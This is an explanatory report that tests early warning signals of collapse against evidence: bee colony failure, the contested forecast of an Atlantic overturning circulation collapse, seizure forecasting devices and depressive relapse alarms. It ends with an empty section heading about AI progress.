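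The field data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five received mite treatment and five, in a second apiary 4 km away, did not. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. Probes recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Proverbio and colleagues detrended the records and calculated the indicators in expanding windows that contained no future data. They measured the trends in the indicators with Kendall's τ and scored how well these trends separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived.

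| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as theory predicts, but they also rose in those that survived. All colonies shrink and cool as winter approaches, and some jumps in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. Mean temperature did best, but with only four collapses and six survivors, guessing would typically give an AUC within about 0.2 of 0.5, so all six values in the table are compatible with no skill.

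The warning dates are less encouraging than the AUC. The researchers chose the alarm level for mean temperature that gave the best trade-off on these same hives. With the 20-minute data, all ten colonies eventually triggered a lasting alarm, including the six that survived. With daily data, the alarm went off for all six survivors but only two of the four colonies that collapsed. Proverbio and colleagues still think an imperfect alert a month ahead could help a beekeeper, and they suggest measuring colony strength directly instead of inferring it from temperature.

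Direct observation also gave earlier warning than statistical indicators in the laboratory populations studied in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*. One of three indicators rose about one generation before the collapse, while the animals' behaviour began to change about twice as early.

An even simpler forecast for the bee study would have been that the hives not treated for mites would die and the treated ones would survive. It would have been right about nine of the ten colonies, for an AUC of 0.92. The researchers deliberately left some hives untreated, so this rule would do less well among ordinary hives with varying numbers of mites. But it relies on the known cause of the collapse, which the generic indicators leave out by design.

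## Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

Carpenter's group could compare Peter Lake with Paul Lake, but the Atlantic has no comparable ocean to serve as a reference. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated when that ocean's main system of currents would collapse, with an original window of 2025 to 2095. Nobody will know for decades whether the estimate was right, but several groups have already tested the method behind it.

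The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools and sinks in the far north, then flows back south at depth. *Atlantic overturning* notes that the AMOC moves heat north across the equator, whereas the Indian and Pacific Oceans carry heat from the equator towards both poles. A collapse would affect sea level, the African and Indian monsoons, and the climate of Europe and North America.

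### Why the current may have a tipping point

In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that such a circulation could have an "on" state and an "off" state. Cold, salty water is dense, and its sinking in the north helps keep the current going, which in turn brings more salt. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern water, less of it sinks and the current slows. The current then carries less salt north, so the water there becomes even fresher.

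A simplified version of a later model by Paola Cessi puts this feedback into one equation:

dx/dt = F − x(1 + 7.5(1 − x)²)

Here x is the difference in saltiness between south and north, on a scale where 1 cancels the effect of the temperature difference on density. F is the fresh water reaching the north, and the strength of the current is (1 − x)². At F = 1.2 the current can settle at a strength of 0.62 or 0.01, depending on its history. If F rises slowly, the strong current weakens to 0.35 at F = 1.48 and then collapses to about 0.03. The strong current returns only when F falls below 0.96.

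The number 7.5 sets the strength of the feedback. If it were below 3, the equation would have no tipping point, and the current would weaken smoothly as F rose.

Researchers disagree about which case resembles the real Atlantic. Simple models often tip, while complex climate models rarely do. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found in its latest report that none of the newest generation of models showed an abrupt collapse this century, though it was less confident of this than in earlier reports. The IPCC rated a collapse before 2100 "very unlikely", its term for a chance of 10% or less. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen replied that such models may be too stable, partly because modellers tune them to the historical climate.

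### From sea temperatures to a date

Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, as a proxy. A weaker current brings less heat to the gyre. They took monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and removed the usual seasonal cycle.

The gyre also warms with the rest of the planet. Earlier researchers corrected for this by subtracting the rise in the global average sea temperature. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the rise, because northern regions warm faster than average and because a factor of 1.95 gave the best match to estimates of the current's strength between 1957 and 2004.

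Next, they assumed how the current approaches collapse. If X is its strength as seen in the proxy, then

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + random disturbances

A and m are constants, and λ is the driving condition, which starts below its critical value, zero by definition. While λ is negative, the current has a stable state at m + √(|λ|/A) and an unstable one at m − √(|λ|/A). The two merge and vanish when λ reaches zero. Disturbances fade at the rate 2√(A|λ|), so the current recovers more slowly as λ rises toward zero, which is called critical slowing down. They also assumed that λ stayed constant until some year and has risen linearly since.

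Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated the recovery rate from the variance inside a moving window. They then extrapolated the square of the recovery rate to zero along a straight line, which is the form expected near a critical point where a stable state vanishes. They tried starting years for the decline from 1910 to 1950 and windows of 45 to 65 years, and the best fit had a start in 1924 and a window of 55 years. On the fitted line, the squared recovery rate fell by about 52% in the 69 years to 1993, the middle of the last window. At the same pace, the remaining 48% takes another 64 years, so the line reaches zero in 2057.

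A second method fitted the equation directly to the monthly data. Its uncertainty range came from simulating 1,000 artificial records with the fitted model, applying the method to each and taking the middle 95% of the resulting dates.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen have changed their predicted window for the collapse twice. Their April 2023 preprint gave 2034 to 2128. The journal version in July gave the window that made headlines, and Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported that the current could collapse "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095". Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen posted new code in September 2024 after finding two coding errors, and published their *Author Correction* in August 2025. The corrected window is 2037 to 2109, with a best estimate of 2065.

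The correction came when the first window had barely opened, so it was not a response to a failed forecast. In just over two years, the start of the window moved nine years earlier and then twelve years later, though nothing in the ocean or the temperature record justified either change.

### Other choices, other dates

Niklas Boers, a climate scientist in Munich who had published his own warning signals for the current in 2021, objected on the day the forecast appeared. He told Science Media Centre Spain (2023) that the current had lost stability over the past century, but that the uncertainties were too large to predict even the decade of a collapse. Science Media Centre Spain also published a more supportive reaction from Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in Potsdam, who said that the tipping point's location remained very uncertain but that the study added to the evidence that it was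 closer than people had thought.

Boers's group then ran the method under different assumptions. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) began with an artificial system that cannot tip. Its average drifts downwards, and its random disturbances gradually become longer-lasting. The second method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a collapse date for every one of 10,000 simulated records. Its equation always has a critical point, so the method assumes that the system can collapse.

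Ben-Yami and colleagues also applied the method to a two-variable version of the Stommel model, which does tip. The predicted tipping dates were too early, even though the standard check of fit looked about as good as it had for the real data. The good fit to the real data was one of the main arguments for the forecast.

In the fitted equation, a disturbance largely fades within about four months, whereas the circulation in climate models varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. With this method, a slow natural swing can therefore look like an approach to the critical point.

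The choice of temperature record matters most. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used HadISST, a data set that fills gaps in the early ship measurements with values pulled towards the average. This reduces the early variance, so the variance grows as more ships report. Of the data sets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST showed rising variance over the whole period. The forecast relies heavily on variance, and its baseline comes from the years before 1924, when measurements were sparse.

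When Ben-Yami and colleagues used other data sets and proxies and allowed for measurement error, the estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to 8065, and some were infinite. They concluded that the available data cannot support a date. They did not dispute that the current may be losing stability, and they consider trends in autocorrelation and recovery rate much less sensitive to these problems than estimated dates.

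The corrected forecast has fared no better. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, replaced the squared term in the equation with a cubic one, which allows a tipping point but does not require one. The cubic model fitted the proxy at least as well, and its best fit was a smooth decline with no collapse. When they applied the original method to 1,000 records simulated from this smooth model, it typically predicted a collapse in the middle of this century.

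They also checked whether the 95% window would contain the true date 95% of the time. The method penalizes small values of the constant A, which rules out many late dates. If the true date were 2174, the method would still produce a window as early as the published one about 15% of the time.

| Change to the method | Dates for the collapse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrected forecast) | 2037 to 2109 | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
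| Subtract global warming once | 2075 to 2288 | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen |
| Remove the limit on small A | 2042 to 2834 | Morr and colleagues |
| The same, with improved code | 2042 to 5108 | Morr and colleagues |
| Weaker assumption about A | 2055 to 2512 | Morr and colleagues |
| Vary the proxy and the data | 2050 to never | Ben-Yami and colleagues |
| Cubic equation | No collapse | Morr and colleagues |

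The earliest predicted collapse dates hardly change, but the latest shift by centuries or millennia. The data barely constrain how late the collapse could come, so the narrow window must depend heavily on the assumptions.

Morr and colleagues found mistakes in the proxy as well. The calculation had skipped a step in weighting grid cells by area and included cells under sea ice, where the water stays at the freezing point. After they corrected both mistakes, the proxy no longer passed the forecast's first test for unusually high variance and autocorrelation. They also could not reproduce the factor of two. The estimates used to calibrate it consist of only five values, and the best-fitting factor was 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they aligned them. The Pacific at similar latitudes has warmed at almost exactly the global rate.

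Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had defended their equation by arguing that it describes any system close enough to this kind of critical point, and that it closely fits simulated collapses in several climate models. Both arguments have some force, but the first applies only near the critical point, and it is unclear how near the Atlantic is to one. They also acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if their model were wrong.

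### Warnings without a tipping point

Even a sound measurement of critical slowing down would not show that a collapse is coming. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the circulation twice while slowly adding fresh water, once with a strong salt feedback and a tipping point, and once with a weak feedback and only a smooth, reversible decline. Variance, autocorrelation and a corrected measure of the recovery rate rose significantly in both runs.

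Both sides of this debate accept that slowing down can occur without a tipping point and so give a false alarm. Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren (2026) accused Boers's group of denying this, but withdrew the remark in a correction the same year because Boers's group had meant a narrower class of systems.

Rietkerk and colleagues also produced the signals from pure noise by changing how the noise was recorded. When measurements became more frequent over time, filling the gaps between them raised the variance. Averaging over a growing number of records raised the autocorrelation but lowered the variance. Checking both statistics would catch either of these errors. Every indicator rose when an instrument registered only values above a threshold while the average increased, so checking both would not catch that error.

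Boers's 2021 study had met a similar objection. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) took climate models that showed no warning signals and sampled them as sparsely as ships had sampled the real ocean. Signals appeared as the coverage improved. The paper also extrapolated one of Boers's indicators and found that it reached its critical value by 2020. This would have been a false alarm if Boers had presented it as a forecast, which he had not. In a later analysis that allowed for errors in the data, his group still found a significant loss of stability, though with a wide spread.

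Arctic sea ice is an earlier example. Some scientists feared that the summer ice would reach a tipping point and vanish abruptly. In 2015 Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman simulated its loss in an idealized climate model that had no critical point and in which the retreat never sped up. The variance of the summer ice area fell, but its autocorrelation still rose, probably because open water stores more heat than thin ice, so disturbances last longer. Wagner and Eisenman also showed that a similar mechanism could raise both statistics without a critical point. Complex models suggest that the ice would return if the climate cooled, so its loss would not be a tipping point even if it were fast.

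### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether the circulation can collapse. According to their report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that it will weaken as the planet warms, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are not enough to separate such weakening from natural variation. They also broadly agreed that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" for the real ocean, partly because of false alarms.

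They disagreed most about whether the current has weakened since 1850. The forecast assumes that it has been moving towards collapse since 1924, but a September 2026 preprint is titled *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*. The opposite view also has recent support. Ben-Yami and Boers, who reject the date, co-wrote *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025).

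Complex models provide little support for the forecast. One analysis put 34 of them under extreme greenhouse gas and freshwater forcing and found weakening in every case but no collapse. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber said in a comment to the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, that this strongly suggested the current was not close to a tipping point. Rahmstorf complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025) that the paper's title and press releases were confusing. He and Sybren Drijfhout have also studied simulations in which deep mixing in the north fails first and the northern circulation shuts down after 2100, so a model that shows no collapse by 2100 may still be heading for one. Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) later corrected the likelihoods they had given for such a shutdown.

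Researchers have also tested the warning signals on simulated collapses, where the outcome is known. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, more than three times the length of the record behind the 2023 forecast. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that tipped with others that did not. The standard indicators had no skill 200 years ahead, and the two groups looked alike until shortly before the collapse. When researchers applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method to a collapse in a complex climate model, most 150-year stretches of data gave the wrong date.

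Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated that collapse in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* and proposed a different kind of indicator, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. If the current removes fresh water from the Atlantic, a slowdown leaves more of it behind, which weakens the current further. In their simulation this transport reached a minimum before the collapse, and data sets that combine models with observations suggest the real current is on the same course.

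The indicator is tied to a known mechanism, so it depends less on a long, uniform record, but its warning comes from a simulation driven by added fresh water. MacGilchrist and colleagues reported that warming may weaken the current in a different way, by reducing the heat the ocean releases to the air, and that freshwater experiments are probably insufficient for judging a future collapse. Utrecht University researchers suggest in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) that the speed of warming may decide whether the current survives. If so, forecasters have no fixed critical value to extrapolate to.

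### What the next decade can show

The corrected window opens in 2037, so a circulation that is still working in 2036 would not count against the forecast. A collapse before 2037 would fall outside the corrected window but inside the original one. Any test before 2037 has to compare the proxy with the path that the fitted model predicts, and the proxy is poorly suited to that. If the critical point is in 2065, the variance should rise by about 16% between 2026 and 2036, but by the forecast's error formula, ten years of data measure the variance only to within about 36%.

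The proxy's average should also fall by roughly 0.13 °C over the decade. But the calculation subtracts global warming twice, so if the oceans and the subpolar gyre both warm by 0.15 °C, the proxy will fall by 0.15 °C even if the current does not change.

Direct measurements are a better but slower test. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that the main array of instruments, which has run since 2004, needs 29 to 67 years of data to detect a decline with 90% confidence, which means between 2033 and 2071. A decline would be weak evidence for the forecast, because nearly everyone expects one. A current that held steady or strengthened into the late 2030s would be more informative, because a system about 30 years from collapse should be weakening at a growing rate.

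A sudden shift in the Gulf Stream would be the most striking evidence for the collapse forecast. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) simulated a collapse in a detailed ocean model. In the simulation, the stream jumped 219 km north within two years near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a gradual northward drift there from 1993 to 2024. If the model is right and the collapse is due around 2065, the jump could come in the 2030s or 2040s, so its absence by 2036 would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

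A sudden cooling of the subpolar gyre would be harder to interpret. Some climate models produce one within about a decade while the wider circulation continues, and it would look like a collapse in the proxy. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen allow that the collapse may be only partial, and the 2026 workshop did not agree on a threshold for calling a change a collapse. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore decide, before any such cooling begins, what measured strength the current must fall below and how long it must stay there to count as a collapse.

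Emissions may also invalidate the forecast's main assumption, that whatever drives the current towards collapse keeps changing at the same steady rate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen point out that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration has risen almost in a straight line. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that this would continue only under the most extreme of the standard emissions scenarios. If emissions follow a lower path and the current survives, its survival will not show whether the forecast was wrong. The 1960 population equation could be defended in the same way, as only a projection.

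## Epileptic seizures and depressive relapse

Seizure forecasts can be tested sooner than the forecast of an Atlantic collapse, a single event that may be decades away. Epileptic seizures, which are bursts of abnormal electrical activity in the brain, recur in the same person, often several times a month, so a researcher can count hits and false alarms within a year. In the 2018 review *Seizure prediction*, Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues report that almost 1% of people worldwide have epilepsy and that drugs fail to control the seizures of about 30% of them. Many of these patients spend less than 1% of their time in a seizure, but they do not know when the next one will come.

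### Why the early successes failed

Before some operations for epilepsy, surgeons place electrodes inside the skull to record brain activity for several days and find where the seizures begin. In the 1990s several groups applied chaos theory and other methods to these recordings and reported changes at least 20 minutes, and sometimes an hour and a half, before a seizure. *Prediction of epileptic seizures*, a 2002 review in *The Lancet Neurology*, described "mounting evidence that seizures develop minutes to hours before clinical onset".

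*Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) cites a 2005 report on two patients, in which a method predicted 92.3% of seizures about 91 minutes ahead, with one false warning every 8.27 hours. Nobody else has reproduced this result. Even if these figures are accurate, the method would give about three false warnings a day. If each lasted three hours, the patient would spend about a third of the time under a false warning.

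Most early tests used a few short recordings made before seizures, sometimes with selected quiet stretches for comparison. These recordings leave out most of patients' ordinary lives, including many nights of sleep, so a method has few chances to raise a false alarm. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that studies of short or interrupted recordings generally reported more correct predictions and fewer false ones than studies of larger data sets.

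The good results disappeared when researchers tried the methods on continuous recordings lasting several days. Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues (2006), in a review also called *Seizure prediction* and usually dated 2007, reported that later evaluations had failed to reproduce the promising findings of the 1990s. They reached "no definite conclusion as to whether seizures are predictable by prospective algorithms".

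A long prediction window, like a vague deadline in other fields, can make a worthless method look good. If a patient has an average of three seizures a day, at random times, a randomly timed warning has a 95% chance of being followed by a seizure within 24 hours. The usual null model is therefore a random predictor that gives as many warnings as the method being tested.

Real seizures cluster, though, and many people have them mostly at certain hours, so a method that only recognises sleep could beat a random predictor. In a stricter check, the researcher keeps the brain recording unchanged and shuffles the gaps between seizures to make, say, 19 false lists of seizure times, then scores the method against each list. If the method does better on the real times than on all 19 false lists, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 20. Earthquake forecasters met the same problem when a crude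 aftershock rule easily beat a null model that ignored clustering.

Tests on artificial data also exposed a problem with the chaos measures themselves. One of them, the correlation density, fell before and during seizures, but rising variance alone might explain the fall.

Contests on shared data have also tested seizure forecasting. In 2007 and 2009, fewer than ten teams entered two competitions based on continuous recordings from three people, and none beat chance. Two much larger contests followed in 2014 and 2016, with more than 1,200 participants between them. The winning entries had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, and the 2014 winner performed only 8% worse on a much larger data set, so luck alone does not explain its score. But these contests used separate ten-minute clips instead of continuous recordings, so their AUCs do not show how many false alarms a patient could expect in a week.

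Seizures remained difficult to forecast from continuous recordings. *Slow modulations of high-frequency activity (40–140 Hz) discriminate preictal changes* describes a pseudo-prospective test on 531 days of recordings with 558 seizures. The method recognised a state that preceded seizures in 13.2% of patients.

### The implanted warning device

NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, built the first device to warn patients of seizures in daily life. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, tested it on 15 people at three hospitals in Melbourne. All had between two and 12 disabling seizures a month that drugs did not control. NeuroVista paid for the trial.

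Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of each patient's brain, with wires running to a transmitter in the chest. A handheld unit received the signals and showed a red light for a high likelihood of seizure, white for moderate and blue for low. The system only recorded signals for the first months. Engineers then trained a separate algorithm for each patient, choosing the 16 most useful of 288 possible measurements of the signal.

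Patients could see the red light only if, on their recorded data, it had caught more than 65% of seizures and done better than chance. The algorithm passed this test for 11 of the 14 patients with enough data. One of the 11 then had the device removed after an infection, so ten used the lights for four months. DiLorenzo and colleagues, who helped to develop the system, list the results for each patient. The last column is the share of seizures that occurred while the red light was on minus the share of time it was on, so random alarms would score about zero.

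| Patient | Seizures | Under red light | Time under red light | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 86% | 27% | 59 |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 31% | 69 |
| 3 | 58 | 56% | 29% | 27 |
| 8 | 36 | 63% | 28% | 35 |
| 9 | 49 | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| 10 | 109 | 54% | 17% | 37 |
| 11 | 11 | 56% | 15% | 41 |
| 13 | 26 | 57% | 28% | 29 |
| 14 | 3 | 100% | 3% | 97 |
| 15 | 21 | 71% | 41% | 30 |

This test was prospective, and the device predicted seizures better than chance. Kuhlmann and colleagues count nine patients for whom it did so, apparently leaving out patient 9, for whom random red lights would do as well about 8% of the time. They wrote in 2018 that the test was still the only successful demonstration of prospective seizure prediction in humans.

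The average hit rate of 66% makes the results look better than they are. The three patients with the best scores had only 13 seizures in total, and a method that catches three out of three seizures could have a true hit rate as low as 29%. Pooling all 323 seizures instead of averaging over patients gives a hit rate of about 53%. In six of the ten patients, the hit rate was below the 65% that their algorithms had needed to reach on the recorded data. Performance usually drops in this way when a method is moved from past data to new events.

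False alarms were common even for patients whose seizures all came under a red light. DiLorenzo and colleagues show two stretches of recording, of 14 and 19 days, with no missed seizures. In total, the red light came on 14 times and five seizures occurred. The blue light did better, as four of the five patients who had one had no seizures while it was on. For patient 14 it was on 88% of the time, so she could have gone swimming on most days with some confidence.

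Cook and colleagues also recorded 11 device-related adverse events in the first four months. Two were serious: one device moved out of place, and one patient had a build-up of fluid. An infection and a reaction at the implant site, both serious, followed within the year. Anxiety, depression, seizure severity and quality of life did not change significantly. According to the registry entry for NeuroVista's *Seizure Advisory System Feasibility Study*, the trial had no comparison group and ended with the status "terminated". Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how often patients prevented a seizure by resting or taking medicine after a red light, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

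The trial also showed how unreliable patients' seizure records are. Patient 3 reported about seven seizures a month before the implant, but the device recorded 127 a month, many of them at night. Patient 12 reported five a month, but the device recorded one every two or three months, and some of his attacks were found to be psychological in origin. A forecasting method scored against diaries could therefore look much better or worse than it was.

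### Risk that rises and falls

The device recorded some patients for up to three years, compared with a few weeks at most in a hospital stay. Such long recordings showed that seizures follow cycles. More than 90% of people with epilepsy have a daily rhythm in their seizures, and many also have cycles that last a week or several weeks. Baud, Proix and colleagues credit long-term devices with the discovery in *Seizure forecasting* and describe a new science of seizure timing that has grown from it.

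The cycles suggest that seizure risk rises and falls, whereas the early studies assumed that a distinct state comes before every seizure and lasts for a fixed time. If risk does rise and fall, a high-risk day may pass without a seizure. This would explain why very different algorithms, run on the same recordings, tend to give the same false alarms and miss the same seizures.

On this view, a false alarm no longer refutes the forecast. Scheffer's group defended its lake indicators the same way. Seizure forecasts can still be tested, however, because a patient has enough seizures for a researcher to check whether they are more frequent in the periods marked as high risk.

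Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, built a forecast of this kind from the NeuroVista recordings. They tracked the variance and autocorrelation of the brain signal and the rate of epileptic spikes, which are brief discharges between seizures. They split each series into a fast cycle averaging 0.64 days and a slow cycle averaging 10.5 days. For each patient, they worked out when in the two cycles seizures had usually occurred, and multiplied the resulting probabilities to get the current risk.

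They tested it pseudo-prospectively, starting after each patient's tenth seizure, using only earlier data and updating the forecast after each new seizure. On average, 77% of seizures came in periods marked as high risk, which covered 9% of the time. By their count, the original device had predicted 58% of seizures, with its red light on for 25% of the time. They caution that studies define time under high risk differently, and the original trial also used only part of the data. Seizures come in clusters, so some of the improvement may come from forecasting that one seizure will be followed by more.

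Their first patient had 151 seizures in 767 days, or about one every five days. In the high-risk periods, which covered 8% of the time, he had about two a day, and in the low-risk periods about one a month. That difference could help him decide when to drive or take extra medicine. But each forecast covers only the next two to four minutes, and even at high risk the chance of a seizure in four minutes is about 0.6%.

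More recent work has focused on less invasive recording and on algorithms that transfer between patients. *Seizure Forecasting Using a Novel Sub-Scalp Ultra-Long Term EEG Monitoring System* (Stirling, Maturana and colleagues, 2021) reports forecasts made from electrodes under the scalp, which spare the patient an operation on the skull. *Seizure forecasting tools, biomarkers and devices* (Nasseri, Grzeskowiak and colleagues, 2024) describes reliable forecasting as increasingly feasible but still undermined by high false alarm rates.

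*Physics-informed graph neural networks for robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction* (April 2026) proposes an algorithm meant to work on patients it was not trained on. That would be an advance, because Kuhlmann and colleagues found no warning sign common to everyone with epilepsy, and many of NeuroVista's algorithms needed retraining about every four months even on the same patient. Good results on stored recordings would still need to be confirmed in live use, where NeuroVista's hit rates fell.

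### Does the brain slow down before a seizure?

Several theoretical models treat the start of a seizure as the crossing of a critical point. If these models are right, variance and autocorrelation should rise beforehand, as in the formula near the start of the report. Two studies published within a year of each other reached opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds from hospital recordings. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. They repeated the comparison with pre-seizure periods of two hours, one hour and half an hour, and checked the results against 19 shuffled sets of seizure times.

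Of the 1,647 brain sites, 235 passed the check for autocorrelation and 190 for variance. At least 80 would be expected to pass by chance. At most of the sites that passed, the indicators fell before seizures, which the researchers called "critical speeding up". After further checks, only two or three of the 28 patients still showed slowing down, at 1% to 2% of their sites.

| | Wilkat and colleagues | Maturana and colleagues |
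|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 14 |
| Seizures | 105 | 2,871 |
| Average recording | About 3 days | About 17 months, with gaps |
| Electrodes | About 59 per patient, across the brain | 16 per patient, near the source of the seizures |
| Timescale | Half an hour to 4 hours before a seizure | Minutes around the onset, and cycles of hours to weeks |
| Slowing before seizures | Two or three patients | Most patients |

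Maturana and colleagues argued that the two findings don't conflict, because the negative studies had looked only at seconds to minutes. Wilkat and colleagues had in fact looked as far back as four hours, but a three-day recording is still too short to show a ten-day cycle. The brain signal is also unstable in the weeks after surgery, which is when hospitals make their recordings.

The evidence of slowing close to the seizure is weaker than it first appears. Maturana and colleagues reported signs of a critical transition in 13 of 14 patients, but three of these showed little slowing beforehand and instead had a sharp drop in autocorrelation as the seizure began. They attributed this to a chance disturbance pushing the brain into a seizure. Because their theory allows autocorrelation either to rise before a seizure or not, it is hard to see what result in these recordings would have counted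 against it.

Both indicators rose over tens of minutes to hours before the first seizure of a cluster in nine of the 14 patients. In four patients, most seizures came while the indicators were falling. The forecast still worked because it learned each patient's own pattern, whether rising or falling. Its success is good evidence that seizures follow cycles in the brain signal, but much weaker evidence for critical slowing down.

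Both groups found strong daily rhythms in variance and autocorrelation, and brain waves slow during sleep whether or not a person has epilepsy. Wilkat and colleagues considered that sleep could hide a true signal, but it could also create a false one in a patient whose seizures tend to come at a certain hour.

A more direct test would disturb the brain slightly and time its recovery. According to *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures*, a brain should respond more strongly to small test pulses as it nears a critical point. *On brain stimulation in epilepsy*, a 2025 review, describes this use of stimulation as underexplored in patients. Lehnertz points out that in such tests generally, a researcher may not know beforehand how small the disturbance has to be, and could set off the change the test is meant to predict.

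### One man's relapse

Psychiatrists have applied the same theory to depression, treating it as a second stable state that a person can tip into. They usually ask people to rate their mood on a phone several times a day, then look for slowing down in the ratings.

The best-known case study, published in 2016, followed a man with a history of depression who answered up to ten questionnaires a day for 239 days. His antidepressant dose was gradually reduced between days 42 and 98 on a double-blind schedule. Around day 127, his depressive symptoms rose suddenly. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* recounts the original finding that critical slowing down came before this relapse.

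A single case chosen because it contains a relapse cannot give a false alarm rate. The cause of any change in the ratings is also uncertain, because the falling dose could have affected them directly. Researchers have still tried a series of methods on the man's openly available record. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* looks for a rise in the average rating rather than for critical slowing down. Restlessness triggered an alarm on day 51, nine days after the dose began to fall and 76 days before the relapse. The rating for feeling "down" briefly crossed its limit on about days 92 and 126, but stayed above it only from day 139, after the relapse.

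*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, from April 2026, tested three such methods on the same man, this time using 12 feelings. Monitoring more feelings makes false alarms more likely. If each feeling's alarm goes off falsely every 370 days on average, as the restlessness alarm was set to do, 12 independent alarms would together give about one false alarm a month.

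### People coming off antidepressants

A stronger test began with a pilot study of seven people who were reducing their antidepressants. The restlessness alarm went off for the two who relapsed, more than two months before they did, and for none of the other five. The researchers had picked restlessness partly because both people who relapsed said they had noticed it beforehand, so it is not very surprising that the alarm was right for all seven.

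Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, then tested the same alarm on 41 new people, after publishing their analysis plan. The participants had recovered from depression and were stopping their medication. They rated their restlessness five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days set each person's normal level. After that, the method updated a weighted average E every day from the day's mean rating Y:

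E(today) = 0.1 × Y(today) + 0.9 × E(yesterday)

The alarm went off when E rose too far above the person's normal level. With the study's settings, the limit settles at about 0.59 standard deviations of the first 28 days' daily ratings above that level. One bad day therefore rarely triggers an alarm, but a modest rise lasting several weeks will.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression returned | 15 | 7 | 22 |
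| Stayed well | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 41 |

The hit rate was 68% and the false alarm rate 26%, well short of the pilot's perfect score. The alarm was right for 29 of the 41 people, while predicting that everyone would relapse would have been right for 22. Ten of the 15 correct alarms came at least a month before the symptoms returned, which would leave time to raise the dose again. With so few people, the true hit rate could be between 45% and 86%.

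The number of false alarms is about what the settings should produce by chance. Smit and Snippe set the system to give a false alarm once every 318 days on average, so over three months it should do so in about a quarter of people whose restlessness has not changed. The share of alarms that were correct, 75%, depends on the relapse rate, and would fall to about 39% in a group where only 20% relapsed.

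This is one of the better results for warning signs in the fields covered so far, but it is not evidence for critical slowing down, because the method tracks the average level of restlessness, an early symptom of depression. Similarly, a beehive's average temperature was a better warning sign than the temperature's variance and autocorrelation.

Studies of the generic signals have been less encouraging. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (2022) found that episodes were more likely when the signals appeared, but many episodes came without them, and the signals' usefulness varied greatly between patients.

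*A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy*, a 2020 review, reports that symptoms fluctuate more before both sudden improvements and sudden setbacks in depression, so a therapist who saw the fluctuations would not know which to expect. According to the review, there are too few studies for firm conclusions.

WARN-D, a much larger study, aims to build a personal early warning system for depression. Its protocol, *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, leaves open which signals will be useful. The researchers plan to test critical slowing down and other proposed signals, and to use machine learning to search the data for patterns. They also plan to repeat one stage with about 500 of the participants to see how stable each person's results are.

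## The claim that AI progress is nearing a critical point

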